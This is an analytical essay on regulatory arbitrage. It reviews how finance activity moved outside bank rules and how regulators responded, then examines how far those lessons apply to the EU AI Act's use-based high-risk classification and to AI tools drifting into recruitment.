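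### Mortgages and the role of technology

Conduits depended on a loophole, but nonbanks can also grow because they offer something customers want. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two explanations for nonbanks' growth in American home lending. Nonbanks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and online lenders grew especially fast. Bank rules became stricter over the same years, so the trend alone cannot show whether regulation or customer demand mattered more.

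The researchers compared how lending changed in places where banks were more or less affected by four developments: higher capital requirements, new rules on the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a different federal supervisor. In all four cases, banks cut back lending where they faced more constraints, and nonbanks partly filled the gap. Better software does not easily explain this difference, because it would have reached most of these places at about the same time.

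These comparisons show that regulation mattered, but not how much of the national growth it caused. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market, in which regulation accounts for about 60 percent of nonbanks' growth and technology for about 30 percent. These estimates depend on how well the model represents borrowers and lenders, so they are less certain than the finding that banks retreated where the rules were tighter.

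Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, and their customers seem to have paid the difference for the convenience of the technology. Applying the same rules to banks and nonbanks would not have removed the appeal of that convenience.

*Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) examines the limits of the shift from banks to nonbanks. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy American mortgages up to a size limit. Larger "jumbo" loans are harder to sell, so the lender usually keeps them. From 2008 to 2017, nonbanks gained about 30 percentage points of the market for loans below the limit, while banks kept around 80 percent or more of the jumbo market.

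Banks' market share jumps by 30 percentage points at the limit. Borrowers just above and just below it are much alike, so their wealth or tastes cannot explain the jump. But the lender's ability to sell the loan changes at the limit. Banks, unlike nonbanks, can use deposits to hold a loan for years, so *B* is much larger for jumbo loans.

The 2022 study also found that an activity can fall outside a rule without leaving the regulated firm. In its model, raising banks' capital requirements to 9 percent reduces the loans they keep by 88 percent. But banks' total mortgage lending falls by only 25 percent, because they sell more of the loans they make. Nonbanks make up much of the remaining drop, and mortgage lending as a whole falls by 10 percent. Market shares alone would not show most of this adjustment.

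According to the study, the risk of lawsuits and enforcement action after 2012 pushed mortgages towards nonbanks more than higher capital requirements did. A firm may therefore leave a category because of how authorities enforce the category's duties, even if it could bear the duties as written.

### A side effect of a liquidity rule

Nonbanks can also gain from a rule that nobody is trying to avoid. Gete and Reher (2020), in *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending*, studied the US liquidity coverage ratio, which regulators proposed in October 2013. It requires large financial institutions to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

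Mortgage bonds guaranteed by the government agency Ginnie Mae counted towards this requirement at full value, while those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac counted at 85 percent. Demand for Ginnie Mae bonds rose, and so did their price. The loans behind these bonds are insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and mostly go to riskier borrowers. Nonbanks make such loans with short-term borrowed money, then sell them to investors as bonds. The higher price increased their revenue and lowered their borrowing costs, so they approved more applicants.

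To isolate this effect, Gete and Reher combined three comparisons: nonbanks with banks, FHA loans with other loans, and the period after the proposal with the period before it. Nonbanks became 15 percent less likely than banks to reject an FHA applicant. The researchers then compared postal areas more exposed to the change with those less exposed. They estimate that the rule accounts for 22 percent of the growth in nonbanks' share of the whole mortgage market from 2013 to 2015, or 1.2 percentage points, and 48 percent of the growth in their share of the FHA market.

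The same comparison for 2011 to 2013, before the rule, found no effect. The results held when the researchers accounted for banks' incentives to avoid regulation. Adding the 22 percent to the earlier estimate of 60 percent would be a mistake because the two studies cover different periods and use different methods.

The cause of this kind of growth is hard to identify from outside. There was no loophole to close in this case, though a regulator who saw nonbanks expanding after a new bank rule might have looked for one. The welfare effects were also mixed, since the more exposed areas had more mortgage defaults but also more home ownership.

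### Swap trading that moved abroad

Business can also move to another country, as when a bank shifts a trade to a foreign subsidiary but keeps serving the same customers. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) treats the border between countries and the line between regulated and unregulated firms as separate weaknesses of financial regulation.

In *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, Beylin (2020) found signs of this in the market for *swaps*, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extensive duties on this market in the United States, in some respects stricter than Europe's. Banks sell swaps to customers, then trade with one another to manage the resulting risks.

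Beylin found that American customers' use of swaps increased after regulation. Trading between banks in the United States fell by nearly half, but American banks' worldwide trading with other banks stayed steady. Most likely, the banks moved their trades with one another abroad and kept selling to customers at home.

This evidence is weaker than that from the mortgage studies. The public data begin in late 2013, after Congress had passed the law, so they provide no clean baseline, and there is no comparison group unaffected by the rules. The domestic and worldwide figures also cover slightly different sets of contracts. Still, the three trends together would be hard to explain without some relocation.

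Beylin concludes that rules to protect customers are harder to escape than rules about dealings between financial firms. The inequality suggests this is because a bank that wants to move a customer's contract abroad may have to persuade the customer to accept unfamiliar law and a foreign counterparty. Two large banks that already have subsidiaries in London can move their trades with each other much more easily. Beylin does not judge whether the relocation was harmful, since that depends on whether the rules were worth having.

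### Leveraged loans and risk that returns to banks

A bank may still fund a loan after it moves to a nonbank. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied guidance that three US federal bank regulators issued in March 2013 to make banks more careful with *leveraged lending*. This means lending to companies that already have high debts or low credit ratings.

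The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors clarified what they expected. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that these nonbanks had looser lending standards than banks. But the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans.

A bank that had once lent to an indebted company may then have been lending to a fund that lent to the company. In that case, the bank is safer in one respect, because the fund's investors take the first losses. But it knows less about the final borrowers, and its supervisor sees a loan to a financial firm instead of a loan to a risky company. This shift is uncertain because money is interchangeable, and a nonbank's extra borrowing need not pay for any particular loan.

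On 5 December 2025, two of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the guidance. They called it "overly restrictive" and said it had contributed to banks' loss of market share to nonbanks, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). The third, the Federal Reserve, had not yet acted when the law firm White & Case wrote *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

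The withdrawal is a rough test of the earlier findings. If the guidance drove the loans away, banks should regain some of them, other things being equal. If nonbanks keep the business, the guidance may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway. But the guidance could still have caused the move, because nonbanks may have built up relationships and expertise since 2013 that banks cannot easily match.

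Trouble at nonbanks can also reach banks in ways other than loans and guarantees. *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, an essay by the economist Gustavo Pessoa for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes some of them. If investors withdraw money from a fund, or its lenders demand more collateral, the fund may have to sell assets in a falling market. Banks can then lose money on similar assets they hold, or on the services they provide to the fund. Pessoa gives no figures for these effects.

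### Private credit and the current size of the nonbank sector

Nonbanks now hold about half of the world's financial assets, according to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That figure is a poor measure of how much activity has moved out of banks, because it includes pension funds, insurers and investment funds, most of whose assets were never on a bank's books. The nonbank share can also rise just because stock prices rise.

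In a May 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported that banks' share of American corporate lending fell from 48 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2025 (Bowman, 2026). Much of that lending moved to *private credit*, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The American private credit market has reached about $1.4 trillion, but it still accounts for only about 10 percent of all corporate borrowing.

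Bowman argues that some of the rules that followed the 2008 crisis were excessive for the risk involved, so banks cut back on lending to companies or charged more for it. She adds that capital rules treat a bank's loan to a private credit fund more favourably than its loan to a creditworthy company. A bank can therefore hold less capital by lending to the fund, which then lends to the company. Over the past decade, bank lending to nonbank financial firms has grown faster than any other category of bank loan.

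Private credit came under strain in 2026. Some borrowers went bankrupt, and lenders worried that AI might undercut some software companies' business. Investors in some funds asked for their money back. By 12 March, shares in Blue Owl, a large private credit manager, had fallen 68 percent from their January 2025 peak, as Bank Director's *Could Private Credit Be the Source of the Next Crisis* reports.

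People disagree about how much this threatens banks. Bowman says banks' loans to private credit funds generally appear to have good collateral, so defaults would have to be abnormally high before banks were at risk. But she also says current reporting groups private credit funds with hedge funds, private equity funds and several other kinds of vehicle. This makes it hard for supervisors to see how large or concentrated the exposure is.

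### How much regulation explains

Bowman's account of the cause is also open to doubt. She was arguing for lower capital requirements on some corporate loans, and the agencies that blamed the leveraged lending guidance were explaining why they had withdrawn it. Both may be right, but both had a reason to emphasise regulation. Bowman cites academic work on the shift to nonbanks but does not estimate how much of the shift the rules caused.

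Some of her own evidence suggests that demand played a part. Private credit funds can act quickly and offer flexible terms. Much of their money comes from investors who agree to leave it in place for years, which suits long, risky loans better than deposits do. Business development companies, a type of fund that lends to smaller firms, make most of their loans at 4 percentage points or more above a benchmark interest rate, while large banks make most of theirs at 2 points or less above it. Many of the funds' borrowers may therefore be companies that a bank would have turned down under any rules.

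Part of the apparent migration is new lending, because a fund's loan to such a company adds to the nonbank share without replacing a bank loan. Gete and Reher found something similar in mortgages, where total lending grew faster in the areas most exposed to the liquidity rule.

Their review of earlier research lists other causes of nonbank growth, including weakly capitalised banks and better legal protection for lenders to nonbanks. Causes can also work together. A tighter rule may give nonbanks their first customers, and the income from those customers may pay for the technology that attracts more. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the growth between regulation and technology.

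The evidence that regulation caused activity to move is strongest for conduits, where the savings, the timing and the comparison between guarantees all support it. It is also strong for mortgages, where researchers could compare places that faced different constraints. Banks' share of overall corporate lending clearly fell, from 48 to 29 percent, but regulation's role in that fall is not well documented.

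## How financial regulators responded, and how far the lessons apply to AI

Financial regulators have tried four main remedies when business moved outside their rules. They have widened the regulated category, regulated the activity regardless of who carries it out, put individual firms under stricter supervision, and reviewed the regulatory perimeter on a schedule. They adopted most of these remedies years after the business had moved.

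Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023), in *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, found a recurring sequence in the history of the American banking perimeter. Firms outside the perimeter start to offer what banks offer, without having to follow most of the rules that apply to banks. Banks then press for regulation of these competitors or for looser rules of their own. The perimeter usually moves only after a scandal or a crisis, and legislators often let existing firms keep operating under the old rules. Di Lucido and colleagues do not claim that every change followed this sequence.

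### Widening the category

Until 1987, the US law on companies that own banks defined a bank as an institution that both accepted deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Financial firms therefore set up "nonbank banks" that did only one of the two, as Jackson recounts in *Regulation in a Multisectored Financial Services Industry* (1999). A retailer could own one and keep its shops, which the law did not allow the owner of an ordinary bank to do. In 1987 Congress widened the definition but let existing nonbank banks continue. It also made exceptions for certain trust companies, industrial banks and credit card banks, so firms could look for ways to qualify for those instead.

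Regulators needed two attempts to regulate conduits, the off-balance-sheet companies at the centre of the 2007 run. After Enron's collapse, new American accounting rules required banks to put many conduits back on their balance sheets. But bank regulators let the banks leave the conduits' assets out when calculating their required capital, and made this exemption permanent in 2004. The assets now appeared in the banks' accounts, but the banks still held very little capital against them.

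In 2009 the accounting standard-setter tightened the test for when a company must include a vehicle it controls on its balance sheet, starting in 2010. This time bank regulators also ended the capital exemption, so banks no longer saved capital on any conduit they had to include. The market for conduits' paper did not regain its 2007 size, but the run had already shrunk it by more than a third, so the new rules don't fully explain the decline.

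The first attempt failed because the accounting rules and the capital rules used different tests. Widening a category in one body of law changes little if the expensive duty depends on a definition in another.

### Regulating the activity, whoever performs it

According to Jackson, swaps do the same job as privately negotiated futures contracts, but American futures law would have made them illegal because they did not trade on a regulated exchange. Regulators and firms argued for a decade about what swaps were. The uneasy compromise of the 1990s was to treat them as private contracts, with hardly any regulation of their own.

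The Dodd-Frank Act attached duties to swap dealing, so a firm that deals in more than a set volume has to register as a dealer, whether or not it is a bank. Beylin found that these duties were harder to escape in sales to American customers than in trades between banks. Many of those trades between banks appear to have moved abroad.

*Stablecoins*, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency, are a newer case. People can use them much like bank deposits. According to Di Lucido and colleagues, a group of US regulators reported in November 2021 that stablecoins fell entirely outside the regulatory perimeter. One large stablecoin, TerraUSD, collapsed the following May. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that lets only approved issuers offer payment stablecoins in the United States and requires them to back each token with safe reserves. It is too early to judge the law's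 results, but its design shows how an activity rule often becomes a licence for a type of firm, because a regulator needs someone to inspect.

### Designating individual firms

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of American financial regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. The council can place a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if two-thirds of the votes, including the chair's, are in favor. It must first find that the firm's distress, size, connections or mix of activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

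The Council designated four firms in 2013 and 2014, and none of them is still on the list. It designated the insurer MetLife last, in December 2014. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and the Council stopped fighting the case in 2018, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold much of its business, and the Council released it in 2016. The sales could count as avoiding regulation or as a success for it, since a smaller GE Capital was less dangerous to everyone else.

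The Council's approach has since swung back and forth. In 2019 it decided to deal with risky activities first and to consider single firms only as a fallback. It reversed this in 2023. A proposal that appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in March would largely restore the 2019 approach:

- The Council would first ask the existing regulators of an activity to deal with a risk, and would turn to a single firm only if that did not work.
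- Before designating a firm, it would have to find that the benefits justify the costs, taking into account how likely the firm is to get into distress. A CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) analysis notes that this is consistent with the court's ruling in the MetLife case.
- A threat would count only if it could do severe damage to the wider economy. The 2023 test was whether events could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
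- The Council would tell a firm under review what it could do to remove the threat.

Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other campaign groups also signed, objects that the proposal would make it harder to designate firms that endanger financial stability. The objection has some force, because designation is meant for firms whose failure is unlikely but would be very damaging, and a firm's distress probably looks least likely when markets are calm and there is still time to act. But designating one firm leaves its competitors free to take over the same risky business.

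The Council has hardly used the power under any version. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a group of government inspectors general, covered December 2019 to July 2024. The Council's designations committee never met in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for the committee to consider. Other committees kept monitoring risks, and member agencies told the inspectors that the Council could do its job without these meetings. The inspectors suggested changing the charter.

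The Council has not yet finalized its 2026 proposal, so the 2023 guidance remains in effect. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July meeting reports that staff had presented the public comments and that work on the guidance would continue. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists only other topics for the meeting on 29 September.

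### Reviewing the perimeter on a schedule

Since 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published regular reports on problems with its perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates. The FCA cannot close gaps in the perimeter itself, because the Treasury and Parliament decide which activities need its authorisation.

"Buy now, pay later" credit shows how long the rest of the process can take. British law exempted interest-free credit that the customer repaid within a year in no more than 12 instalments. The exemption suited small arrangements between shops and their customers, but online lenders later built a large business on it. In February 2021 a review for the FCA called for urgent regulation, and the government agreed the same day. Parliament approved the legislation in 2025, with a start date of 15 July 2026.

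It therefore took more than five years to close a gap that the regulator and the government both recognised. Regular reviews help identify problems, which is valuable when nobody else is responsible for looking for them, but they do much less to speed up the fix.

### The dispute between activity-based and entity-based rules

An *entity-based rule* applies to a type of firm, such as a bank. An *activity-based rule* applies to an activity, such as lending, whoever carries it out. Most rules that protect financial firms against failure are still entity-based.

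Haley (2024), in *Dynamic Financial Markets, Static Regulatory Frameworks*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, argues against relying on rules written for particular types of firm. Technology keeps blurring the differences between types, so a rule for one pushes risk towards another that may have less capital and less skill in managing it. Haley's example is March 2020, when investors rushed to turn their assets into cash at the start of the pandemic. Banks, which had spent a decade building up capital, held steady. The trouble came from the nonbanks that had taken over some of their business. Haley concludes that the reforms had made banks stronger but left the financial system less stable.

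Activity-based rules also treat competitors alike and let the regulator specialise. But some risks appear only when one firm combines several activities. Fernando Restoy and colleagues made this argument about fintech and large technology companies in 2021, when Restoy chaired the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world.

Banking is the simplest example of activities that are riskier together than apart. A firm that takes deposits and keeps them in cash can always repay them. A firm that makes ten-year loans with money it has borrowed for ten years is also fairly safe from a run. But a firm that funds ten-year loans with deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow is exposed to one, and separate rules for deposits and loans could miss the problem. Similarly, a technology company that runs a marketplace, handles its payments and lends to its sellers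 can create dependencies that no single licence covers. Jackson mentions a related criticism that if each activity has its own regulator, there may be no authority responsible for whether the whole firm is sound.

People can support activity-based regulation for opposite reasons. Haley wants it to bring more firms under adequate regulation, whereas FSOC's "activities first" approach would subject fewer firms to stricter supervision. The U.S. Treasury presents FSOC's approach as a focus on the sources of risk, while Public Citizen sees it as a retreat.

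Few supporters of entity-based or activity-based rules want to get rid of the other kind. Haley proposes a hybrid that keeps entity-based rules but makes them more consistent. Pessoa's essay for the CLS Blue Sky Blog proposes adding an activity-based layer to existing supervision. It would start with data on how banks and nonbanks are connected, and would not regulate every fund like a bank.

### Jackson's warning about definitions

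In 1999, Howell Jackson, a law professor at Harvard, examined what happens when regulators define their categories by function. Jackson distinguished formal definitions, which depend on a clear legal fact such as a bank charter, from functional definitions, which describe what a firm or product does.

Formal definitions are easy to apply but also easy to avoid. In the early 1980s, for example, securities firms offered money market funds that let customers write cheques. The funds worked much like bank accounts but had no bank charter, so most bank rules did not apply.

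Functional definitions follow the purpose of a rule more closely, but they cover too much. American law presumes that any entity with more than 40 percent of its assets in securities is an investment company. Taken literally, this test would cover banks, pension funds and industrial groups that own their subsidiaries through shares. A typical definition of insurance also covers ordinary product warranties.

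The boundaries between regulatory categories are also vague. One bank sold loans that it would cancel if the borrower died. The state insurance commissioner called this insurance, and federal bank regulators called it banking. In such disputes, courts usually ask which feature predominates, a test that Jackson calls subjective and open to manipulation.

Legislators add exceptions to functional definitions, and firms then design products to fit the exceptions. Jackson identifies four kinds of exception, with examples from American law as it stood in 1999.

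| Exception | Example | What firms did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Small scale | Investment pools with fewer than 100 investors | Hedge funds kept below the limit |
| Expert or wealthy customers | Pools open only to investors with large portfolios, including individuals with over $5 million invested | Funds could grow without the usual investor protections |
| Regulated elsewhere | Banks did not have to register as securities brokers | Banks offered cheap share dealing without following brokers' rules |
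| Foreign business | Some insurers based in Bermuda | They sold certain cover to Americans outside local insurance rules |

Jackson also found that regulators often helped firms change categories. Bank regulators formally approved new products that resembled insurance or brokerage, and defended them in court. The firms a regulator supervises constantly press it to allow profitable new business, and it has little reason to refuse if they look solvent. Customers also tried to have their contracts reclassified, but only after losing money. They claimed the contracts were securities because securities law would let them sue.

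Functional regulation would not end any of this. The economist Robert Merton had argued for organising regulation around a few basic financial functions, but Jackson predicted that firms would relabel those functions to fall under the cheapest rules, and that exceptions would build up again. One set of rules also cannot always apply to everyone. American brokers' capital rules, for instance, rely on market prices, which most bank loans do not have.

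Jackson advises spending less time on whether a new product looks more like a deposit or a security, and more on whether it raises the concerns each set of rules exists to address. A deposit-like product that could suffer a run needs protection against runs, whatever its seller calls it.

### Where AI resembles finance

The inequality from the financial cases, *S* > *C* + *B*, also applies to an AI provider deciding how to present a product. *S*, the saving from lighter rules, is nearly the whole cost of compliance, since minimal-risk systems have no mandatory duties. *C*, the cost of moving, can be low because the provider writes the intended purpose. But it is not zero, because a provider that wants to sell to recruiters has to tell them what the product does.

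*B*, the benefit a firm gives up by avoiding a category, is probably small too. An AI provider that stays out of the high-risk category loses nothing comparable to a bank's deposit insurance, except perhaps the trust of cautious customers. In theory, then, AI firms have at least as much reason to avoid a category as banks had.

Close substitutes are also available. If compliance costs make a dedicated recruitment system too expensive, an employer can paste the CVs into a general assistant instead. This is like a borrower turning from a bank to a nonbank, except that the employer may already be paying for the assistant.

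Risk can also return to regulated firms through their suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines this in British financial services and three other areas of regulation. A bank that uses an AI agent remains responsible for what the agent does, but the companies that built and adapted the agent hold much of the knowledge needed to control it. These companies may keep that knowledge confidential, or they may be unaware of a risk, which may appear only when their components work together.

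Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach those suppliers. Microsoft funded the work, but such regulation would put more duties on companies like Microsoft, so the funding is not an obvious reason to discount the paper's conclusion. The paper is a legal analysis and does not measure how often such failures happen.

The comparison with conduits is imperfect here. A bank that guaranteed a conduit could read its own contract and work out what it might owe. The banks also bore most of the losses, which eventually gave them a reason to care. When an AI tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss and usually has no contract with the employer or the provider.

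### Do AI developers design around categories?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that developers learn to fit their systems to regulatory categories without making the systems safer. It expects firms to reduce their formal exposure instead of the actual harm, move functions to another company or country, pass risk to their customers, and replace a regulated practice with a similar one that attracts less attention. The paper calls these responses rational. It predicts them from complex systems theory and does not study what AI firms have done.

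The prediction is plausible because every item on that list has a counterpart in the financial cases above, but there is little direct evidence from AI. The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so few firms have had much to gain from avoiding them. In New York City, few employers published the audits that a law on hiring software requires, but this could be avoidance, ordinary non-compliance or a belief that the law did not apply to them.

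The clearest example comes from AI hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the US government rewrote the limits to cover the A800.

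This shows that an AI company will redesign a product to fit a numerical limit when enough money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about software categories, because the export rule could close off an entire market while the high-risk category only makes a sale more expensive, and because chip speeds are much easier to measure than an assistant's purpose. It is reasonable to expect companies to design around AI categories to some extent, but there is no basis yet for saying how much.

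### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the financial cases involve someone who gained from lighter rules, but category drift often does not. For example, a recruiter who asks an AI office assistant for the three strongest candidates wants to finish the task and may never have heard of high-risk systems. The growth of nonbanks after the liquidity rule that Gete and Reher studied is a closer match to drift, because no one was trying to escape a rule in that case either.

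The office assistant also moves in the opposite direction from mortgages, which left the strictly regulated category. It starts in the lightest category and gradually takes on work that belongs in a stricter one, while its classification stays the same. In the financial cases, a regulator could look for business disappearing from supervised firms, but the assistant's drift produces no shrinking market share to investigate.

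AI products can also change much faster than financial ones. A bank needed lawyers, guarantees and investors to set up a conduit, and nonbanks took years to win their share of the mortgage market. An administrator can remove an approval step in an afternoon, and a provider can replace the model behind thousands of customers' tools in a day. An annual review like the FCA's could still show that a whole type of product no longer fits the rules, but it would be far too slow to notice when an individual tool stops fitting them.

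Speed also matters for supervision. Reed and colleagues argue that checking a firm's conduct after the event no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts autonomously. They object to the usual answer, that a firm is responsible for its AI as it is for its staff, because an agent is less predictable than an employee and cannot reliably explain why it acted.

Regulators also have less data on AI than on finance. Banks regularly report their assets, and American mortgage lenders report individual applications, so economists could compare lenders and places. No one regularly reports which AI tools can send email or which ones rank people. Financial data also have gaps, particularly for private credit, but they are otherwise extensive.

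Regulators can also use a bank's balance sheet to scale its burden to its risk. A bank that lends twice as much holds roughly twice the capital. AI duties have no comparable unit of scale. A system is usually either in the high-risk category or outside it, so entering the category can bring all the compliance costs at once. That gives a firm more reason to keep its system just outside the category, or to avoid finding out that the system has entered it.

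Finally, a single company may supply the model that thousands of deployers use. Finance has concentrated suppliers too, but a model update can alter all the products that use the model at once. This strengthens the case for entity-based rules, which some researchers have proposed for the largest AI developers, because regulators could reach many tools through one firm. These rules could not replace rules on use, because they would not reveal that a particular customer had begun to use its assistant to reject applicants.

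### Which financial findings carry over

A finding about how people write and read legal definitions should apply to AI better than one that depends on bank capital or deposit insurance.

| Finding from finance | Does it apply to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Firms avoid a category when the saving is large enough | Probably, for choices that a provider makes before release | Drift after release can happen without any saving |
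| Firms redesign products around precise definitions, and broad definitions need exceptions | Yes | The problem comes from legal language and would arise in any industry |
| Risk returns through contracts and other connections | Yes, with different victims | The people harmed are often outside the chain of contracts |
| A review that someone must choose to start may never start | Yes | An AI tool can change without giving anyone a reason to look |
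| Rules change after a crisis, and existing firms keep the old terms | Partly | The EU did not wait for a crisis, but mostly exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly |
| Regulation explains about 60 percent of nonbanks' growth in mortgages | No | The estimate is specific to one market and period |

The cost difference between categories still matters after release, but later than in finance. It affects how the company responds when its lawyer notices the recruiter misusing the assistant, but it doesn't cause the misuse. Reclassifying the tool would bring the full cost of the stricter duties, while leaving it alone costs nothing until a regulator or a rejected applicant asks questions. The financial evidence suggests that many firms would respond to this incentive, though no one has yet measured this effect for AI.

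## Triggers based on what the system is used for

Whether a recruiter's AI office assistant has changed category depends on which fact triggers the law's stricter duties. Under a function-based trigger, software that ranks job applicants is subject to those duties regardless of how old its model is or how many users it has. The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules of this kind. New York City has enforced a much shorter law on hiring software since July 2023, and Colorado has rewritten its law on "consequential decisions" once.

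The main guide to the EU rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. A final version was due by the end of the year, but by early December there was no sign that the Commission had adopted one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is also taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out.

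### The European test

A provider has up to five questions to answer before it releases a product:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Does that purpose fall under a regulated product or a listed use?
4. If it is a listed use, is the system's task minor enough for an exception?
5. Does the system profile people, which rules the exception out?

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes some ordinary software, but a product built on a language model will almost always meet it. Most of the difficulty lies in the intended purpose. The European Commission interprets "intended to be used" as referring to the purpose the provider defined. If that purpose doesn't include ranking applicants, the system is not high-risk on that ground, even if a customer uses it that way. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose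 that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

A provider could otherwise choose its system's category by how it describes the system, so the European Commission limits this. If a provider presents a system as useful for many kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where the system can perform them and the provider could have foreseen them. The Commission considers materials such as instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documents.

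A provider also can't keep its system out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. Suppose a vendor's terms forbid using its assistant for recruitment, but its website shows a manager asking it to pick the best of forty CVs. Under the draft, the vendor has a high-risk system. To avoid that, it would have to describe the limits on use clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

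Under the draft, a company that advertises a general assistant "for every team" would have to exclude the listed uses everywhere or accept the high-risk duties. An assistant that seems to drift into the high-risk category when people start using it for recruitment may therefore have been high-risk since its release.

A court might read the Act more narrowly than the Commission does. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, so a provider could argue that this excludes any use it never mentioned. The Commission's reading is still easy to defend, because otherwise providers could reduce their duties by describing their products vaguely.

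### Regulated products and listed uses

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This happens when the product is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an assessment by an outside body, and the system is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The 2026 amendment narrowed this rule. Under the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that serves only convenience, performance or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

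The other route is a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex exhaustively lists particular uses within each area, so being used in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk.

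Similar uses can be treated differently. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, but assessing a company's accounts is not. The European Commission adds that assessing an owner who is backing a loan to the company also falls outside this use, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. The owner could still lose a house over that loan, so whether a use is listed depends more on the type of decision than on the size of the possible harm.

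### Exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed use if its task is too minor to materially affect the outcome. To qualify, the system has to meet only one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's draft.

| The system only... | Example that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking them, or marking some as "less useful" |
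| improves finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Replacing an official's assessment without proper human review |
| prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case at hand |

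The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it doesn't require a separate test of how risky the system is, so a system that meets a condition can be exempt even though some risk remains.

The provider decides whether an exception applies, but must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database before release. National authorities can ask for those reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages customers to check the database before buying the system.

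These safeguards apply only to a provider that admits its system has a listed use. A provider that thinks its office assistant has nothing to do with recruitment has no exception to claim, so it does not register it. The database will therefore do little to help find the tools most likely to drift.

A system cannot qualify for an exception if it *profiles* people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. For example, the European Commission says that software that checks a company's recruitment decisions for departures from its usual pattern could qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement.

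In recruitment, profiling leaves little room for exceptions, because a tool that estimates how well an applicant suits a job is evaluating a person from personal data, however modest its role. The law firm McCann FitzGerald takes much the same view in its *Employment Spotlight*, saying that the exceptions offer employers limited relief, mostly for logistical, informational or retrospective functions that do not shape outcomes.

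### Human approval and linked systems

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by requiring a person to approve its output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems, and it affects classification only as evidence that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. An assistant that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every rejection.

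A system categorized by its use stays in the same category when people gradually stop checking its output, so the trigger doesn't respond to the loss of oversight. An assistant that sends rejections by itself is in the same category as one that only suggests them, although the applicant has lost the safeguard of human review.

When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 of the Act requires it to take into account how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them, how many people they could harm, and how reversible the outcome is. These factors can change the list, but they do not determine whether a particular system falls under a listed use.

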